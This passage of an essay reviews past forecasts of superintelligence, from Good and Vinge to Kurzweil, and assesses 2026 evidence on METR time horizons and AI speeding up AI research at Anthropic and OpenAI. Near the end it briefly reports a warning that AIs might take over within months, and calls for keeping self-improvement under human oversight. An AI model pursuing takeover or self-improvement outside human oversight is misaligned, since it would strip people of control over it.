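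Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on predictions of human-level AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. For 55 of these, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate how long the predictor was likely to live. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, put the date within five years of the predictor's probable death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around that death, about nine would have fallen that close to it.

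This tests only the strictest form of the law. A person who hopes to be saved should be happy with any date in her lifetime, such as one twenty years away if she is forty. Comparing ages is a better test, because if people fit their forecasts to their lives, seventy-year-olds should expect a much shorter wait than thirty-year-olds. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, finds a correlation of −0.017 between age and the predicted wait, so age accounts for about 0.03 per cent of the variation.

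The result does not fully clear the extropians, because most of the predictions came from other people and concerned human-level AI, which would not by itself save anybody's life. AI Impacts notes that the law might still hold for predictions of uploading or the singularity, which could save lives.

Armstrong and Sotala did find a different pattern, in which about a third of the predicted dates fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecast was made. The 15 predictions that had already failed were distributed in much the same way. Researchers possibly favor twenty years because it is soon enough to make their work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. If people predict "twenty years" in every decade, most of them must be wrong.

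Their most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like those of amateurs, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The column they had used recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, for example from a model or on an expert's authority. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

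| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead held in every group except "others", although some groups were very small. People who worked on general AI were the most optimistic. Wishful thinking would produce this result, but so would a sensible choice of career, since people who think a technology is near have more reason to work on it.

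AI Impacts also cut the 95 dated predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries that were not really about general AI. The median date stayed at 2030. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the public statements often gave earlier dates, by roughly a decade. People with exciting opinions are probably more likely to announce them, so a movement's best-known forecasts may make its members look more excitable than they are.

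### Motives and evidence

When someone has a motive for holding a belief, the fact that they hold it is weaker evidence that it is true, but the motive is not evidence that it is false. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive this century. You then meet an engineer with nothing at stake, who would have a 60 per cent chance of believing in it if it were coming and a 20 per cent chance if it were not. Learning that she believes in it should raise your estimate to about 56 per cent. If she were instead so afraid of death that she would believe in it either way, you would learn nothing from her belief, and your estimate would stay at 30 per cent.

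You can check her arguments yourself, whatever made her look for them. The main risk is that she may have collected every argument on one side and none on the other.

Sceptics have motives too. In 1950 Turing described the "Heads in the Sand" objection, that thinking machines would be so dreadful that we should hope and believe they are impossible. He suspected it was common among intellectuals because they value thinking most highly, and wrote that it called for consolation more than refutation. Broderick suspected a similar motive in people who say life would have no sweetness without death, and compared them to prisoners who have talked themselves out of wanting to escape.

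Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, objects that phrases such as "Rapture of the Nerds" make the debate look illegitimate without answering anyone's arguments. A psychological explanation of belief in the singularity can also become impossible to refute. If it attributes Kurzweil's belief to hope and Yudkowsky's to fear, it could fit any believer.

A better way to tell wishful belief from reasoned belief, suggested by Armstrong and Sotala, is to imagine that a prediction came from somebody else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, and check whether it becomes more or less convincing. Something similar happened to Joy, who found a passage troubling before he learned that Kaczynski had written it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applies the same tools to Kurzweil's forecasts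 and to the work of Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, two philosophers who criticized AI.

AI Impacts proposes checking for wishful thinking by seeing whether the people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it soon. Yudkowsky kept expecting a sudden leap after he had begun to dread it. This suggests that his belief didn't come simply from a wish to be rescued, though it could still have come from a wish to be doing the most important work in the world.

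Another sign of reasoned belief is a willingness to say what would count against it and to change one's mind when that evidence appears. Vinge listed signs that would suggest the singularity was not coming, and Chislenko gave up his belief in a single moment of change after watching several exciting curves flatten. Sotala, who worked at the institute Yudkowsky had founded, publicly admitted the mistake in his and Armstrong's study of predictions. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Sotala, 2016), he said he was embarrassed and noted that Grace had found the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

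## How have the forecasts held up by December 2026?

By December 2026, the earliest dates forecast for superhuman machines had passed, but the best-known ones had not. No machine met Good's definition of ultraintelligence, which requires surpassing everyone at every kind of thinking. But AI was improving fast and doing part of the work of AI research, and well-informed people disagreed about whether a takeoff had begun.

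### The scorecard

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1958 | A really useful artificial brain between about 1972 and 1988 | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | The same, in about 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine by 2000, "more probable than not" | Did not happen |
| Moravec | 1988 | A supercomputer with the brain's raw power before 2010 | Happened, by his estimate of the brain |
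| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 essay, early version | Computers match the brain in about 2035 and the runaway starts | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 essay, later version | The same, in 2021 | No runaway started |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open |
| Hanson | 1998 | Explosive economic growth in about 2150 | Open |
| Yudkowsky | 2000 | The singularity, with a target date of 2010 | Missed |
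| More | 2002 | A surge between 2020 and 2100, probably mid-century | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029, the singularity in 2045 | Open |

Moravec's forecast is the most instructive. Supercomputers reached ten trillion operations a second before 2010, as he expected, but nobody had a thinking program to run on them. The arrival date of machine intelligence depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Moravec could graph the first but had to guess the other two. Vinge and Bostrom also relied heavily on hardware, so if superintelligence arrives within the periods they predicted, they will have been right partly by luck.

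The open forecasts can't all be right. If a superintelligence appeared in 2029, Vinge and Bostrom would be right and Kurzweil's date for the singularity would probably be years too late. If the economy then began growing explosively, Hanson's date would be wrong by more than a century.

The next big test is Kurzweil's forecast that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. In 2010 he rated his own past forecasts 86 per cent accurate, but he was also the one deciding which counted as correct, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) mentions independent estimates that were much lower.

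The ordinary extropians did no better than the famous ones. In the 2002 poll of their email list, respondents predicted, on average, that the next event to reshape humanity's future would come in 2017. That looks like a miss, though a generous reading could count the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in June 2017.

### Were they right about anything else?

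The extropians were far too optimistic about technologies that rearrange matter. Krieger predicted full nanotechnology in 20 or 25 years. That time has passed, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. In 1995 Drexler, Szabo and five others estimated when people would have indefinite lifespans and when self-reproducing machines would be consuming asteroids. Neither has happened, and no cryonics company has revived a patient.

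The extropians' forecasts about digital technologies held up much better. Bitcoin, which started in 2009, is the kind of private electronic money that Finney and Szabo wanted. Software now carries out Szabo's smart contracts, and people bet large sums on prediction markets. The political effects have been smaller than the extropians hoped, since governments still issue the money most people use.

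A programmer can change a program, test it and send it round the world in an afternoon, but a biologist who wants to know whether a drug slows ageing in mice has to wait for the mice to get old. This difference supports More's view that the physical world would hold back even a very clever machine. It doesn't support his guess that people would stop ageing before anyone became superintelligent, and by 2026 superintelligence looked more likely to come first.

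### How fast is AI improving?

The best-known measure is the time horizon, used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a certain kind of bug takes an engineer five hours to fix and a model fixes half of such bugs, its horizon is about five hours, even if the model needs only ten minutes.

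In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached as much as 27 hours on new, harder tasks, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. METR's older estimate was seven months, or roughly threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when it succeeds at a task, took up a sizable share of the companies' computing. The slowdown had not happened by November 2026.

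The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62.

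Doubling a task's length doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's time horizon most of the way from 2 minutes to 30. Above half an hour, longer tasks get steadily harder, so the small difference in difficulty between shorter tasks can't explain the rise since March 2025.

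Even specialists have trouble forecasting these numbers a year ahead. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model had scored about 12 hours, and Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November figure, 27 hours, was close to her original guess, though it came from a harder set of tasks.

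All these results are for work that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The best designs had still improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress may have sped up much less in work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

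### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The intelligence explosion depends more on how much AI helps to build better AI than on how good it is at software in general. The laboratories' figures are large but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because its model Claude wrote much of it. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Approving 800 lines of code is not necessarily eight times as much work as carefully writing 100.

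METR tried to measure the effect on progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

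METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check this conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public evidence relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included models from all developers, it had grown only 1.4 times as fast.

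Many specialists had expected less. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", defined as roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. The company said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

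In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) adds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years of progress, compared with fourteen if it doubles every year, to two, four and then eight times the old rate.

### Two less exciting explanations

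The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), suggests that Anthropic mastered reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models are trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced them. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI systems doing research, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly in late 2025. If each company sped up once, when it mastered the same technique, there is less reason to attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI-driven research.

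This is a serious objection to the public evidence, though METR also saw evidence that outsiders can't assess. If reinforcement learning caused a single jump, Anthropic's scores should keep rising at the new rate in 2027. If AI research assistants caused it, the rate should keep increasing as the assistants improve.

A second piece of evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so late mastery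 of it can't explain this change.

A backlog of research might explain the faster improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. The old rate of improvement is a poor guide to how much research had accumulated, because it was low partly due to the failure to scale up. So the fact that nine months at the new rate bring as much improvement as five years did at the old one doesn't rule out a two-year backlog.

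Loss is also an incomplete measure of ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a break that does not appear in two capability indexes. As a possible explanation, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

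The laboratories published these figures partly because they were worried. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and cross each one only once they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

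### What the early believers got right and wrong

Good imagined a vast neural network taught by reward and punishment, which is close to what companies now build. The feedback loop he predicted also exists in part. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, has improved algorithms used in training the language model it runs on.

Other parts of the early picture look wrong. There was no sign of Good's "critical size". AI became useful well short of ultraintelligence, and the public has watched it improve for years. People have had time to argue about it, pass laws on it and invest their savings in it.

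Yudkowsky expected a few clever programmers to write a seed AI that would then improve itself. In practice, building AI has taken large companies and enormous amounts of computing. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) says that OpenAI's system may have used as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, in September 2026.

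The machines also learned from human writing instead of being built from a programmer's theory of intelligence, which has made their abilities very uneven. In the same autumn that AI solved a problem that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve, the models METR tested were still worse than people at judging a philosophical argument. A seed AI was supposed to be best at redesigning itself, but today's systems are best at whatever people have written about at length or can check automatically.

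No single project has left the others behind. OpenAI led for a while after its 2024 speedup, and then Anthropic caught up. So far, this fits Hanson's side of the 2008 debate better than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky expected a single runaway machine only after a machine could improve itself without people, and no machine has reached that point.

### What can a smooth curve show?

The steady rise in time horizons is evidence against a sudden break up to now, but much weaker evidence about a later one. Even with a perfect record of the trend, we couldn't predict when a break would come without knowing the level of ability at which research no longer has to wait for people, and nobody knows what that level is.

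The world could also change abruptly while the curve stayed smooth. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, in the autumn of 2028. A company could then hand over to AI projects that now take an employee a year, even though progress had stayed on trend. This would not confirm the discontinuity thesis by its strict definition, though the distinction would matter little to many of the people affected.

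The measurements also get worse as the models improve. Long tasks are expensive to create, and few people have the time to attempt them for comparison. When METR estimated one model's horizon at 12 hours early in 2026, the error range was about 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly too easy for the best models. A jump from 30 hours to 300 might therefore look like a very wide error bar. It would probably also happen first in an unreleased model, so the public curve would show it late.

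### Has the takeoff begun?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025, in a line that Klainerman quotes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The evidence from that time doesn't support him. METR found that the AI models of early 2025 slowed down experienced open-source programmers. Newer models sped programmers up, but METR could no longer measure by how much, partly because some developers refused to do certain work without AI. In METR's study of Anthropic, the period of faster progress starts after October 2025, several months after Altman's announcement.

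Altman's claim of a "takeoff" was premature, but it may have become true by the end of 2026 if the word means that AI is making AI research noticeably faster. No measurement supports the stronger meaning, suggested by the event horizon of a black hole, that the process can no longer be stopped. People still choose the goals, pay for the chips and make the most important advances.

Klainerman, a mathematician, doubts that a takeoff is near. He accepts that systems such as AlphaEvolve improve parts of themselves, but argues that this is very different from a self-sustaining process. He compares it to trying to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but still can't get them to work together as a living cell. He also argues that training only makes a machine better at goals that people supply, and asks what goal a programmer could set that would lead it to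 invent calculus or quantum mechanics.

The comparison with life is a useful warning against counting components, but the parts of AI research already work together, with people filling the gaps, so the question is how fast those gaps are shrinking. Klainerman's point about new ideas is stronger, because measured progress is weakest in judgement and originality. Even so, evolution produced minds that discovered calculus, though it had no such goal. A runaway might also need only many ordinary improvements, which make up most AI research.

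Forecasts made in late 2026 differ widely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects superintelligence in 2027. The economist Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Their views are closer than these dates suggest. Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 per cent. Both think the danger is great enough to need a serious plan. After METR's report, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AIs might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

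There are still many sceptics, as Mowshowitz notes. Some of the disagreement is about what happens after AI reaches human level. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) thinks many people who aren't worried expect human-level AI soon but expect it to change the physical world slowly. She proposes to measure a takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress at the old human pace those fields would make in one calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff implies a huge number, while More's surge implies a modest one, at least at first, because somebody still has to build and test the batteries.
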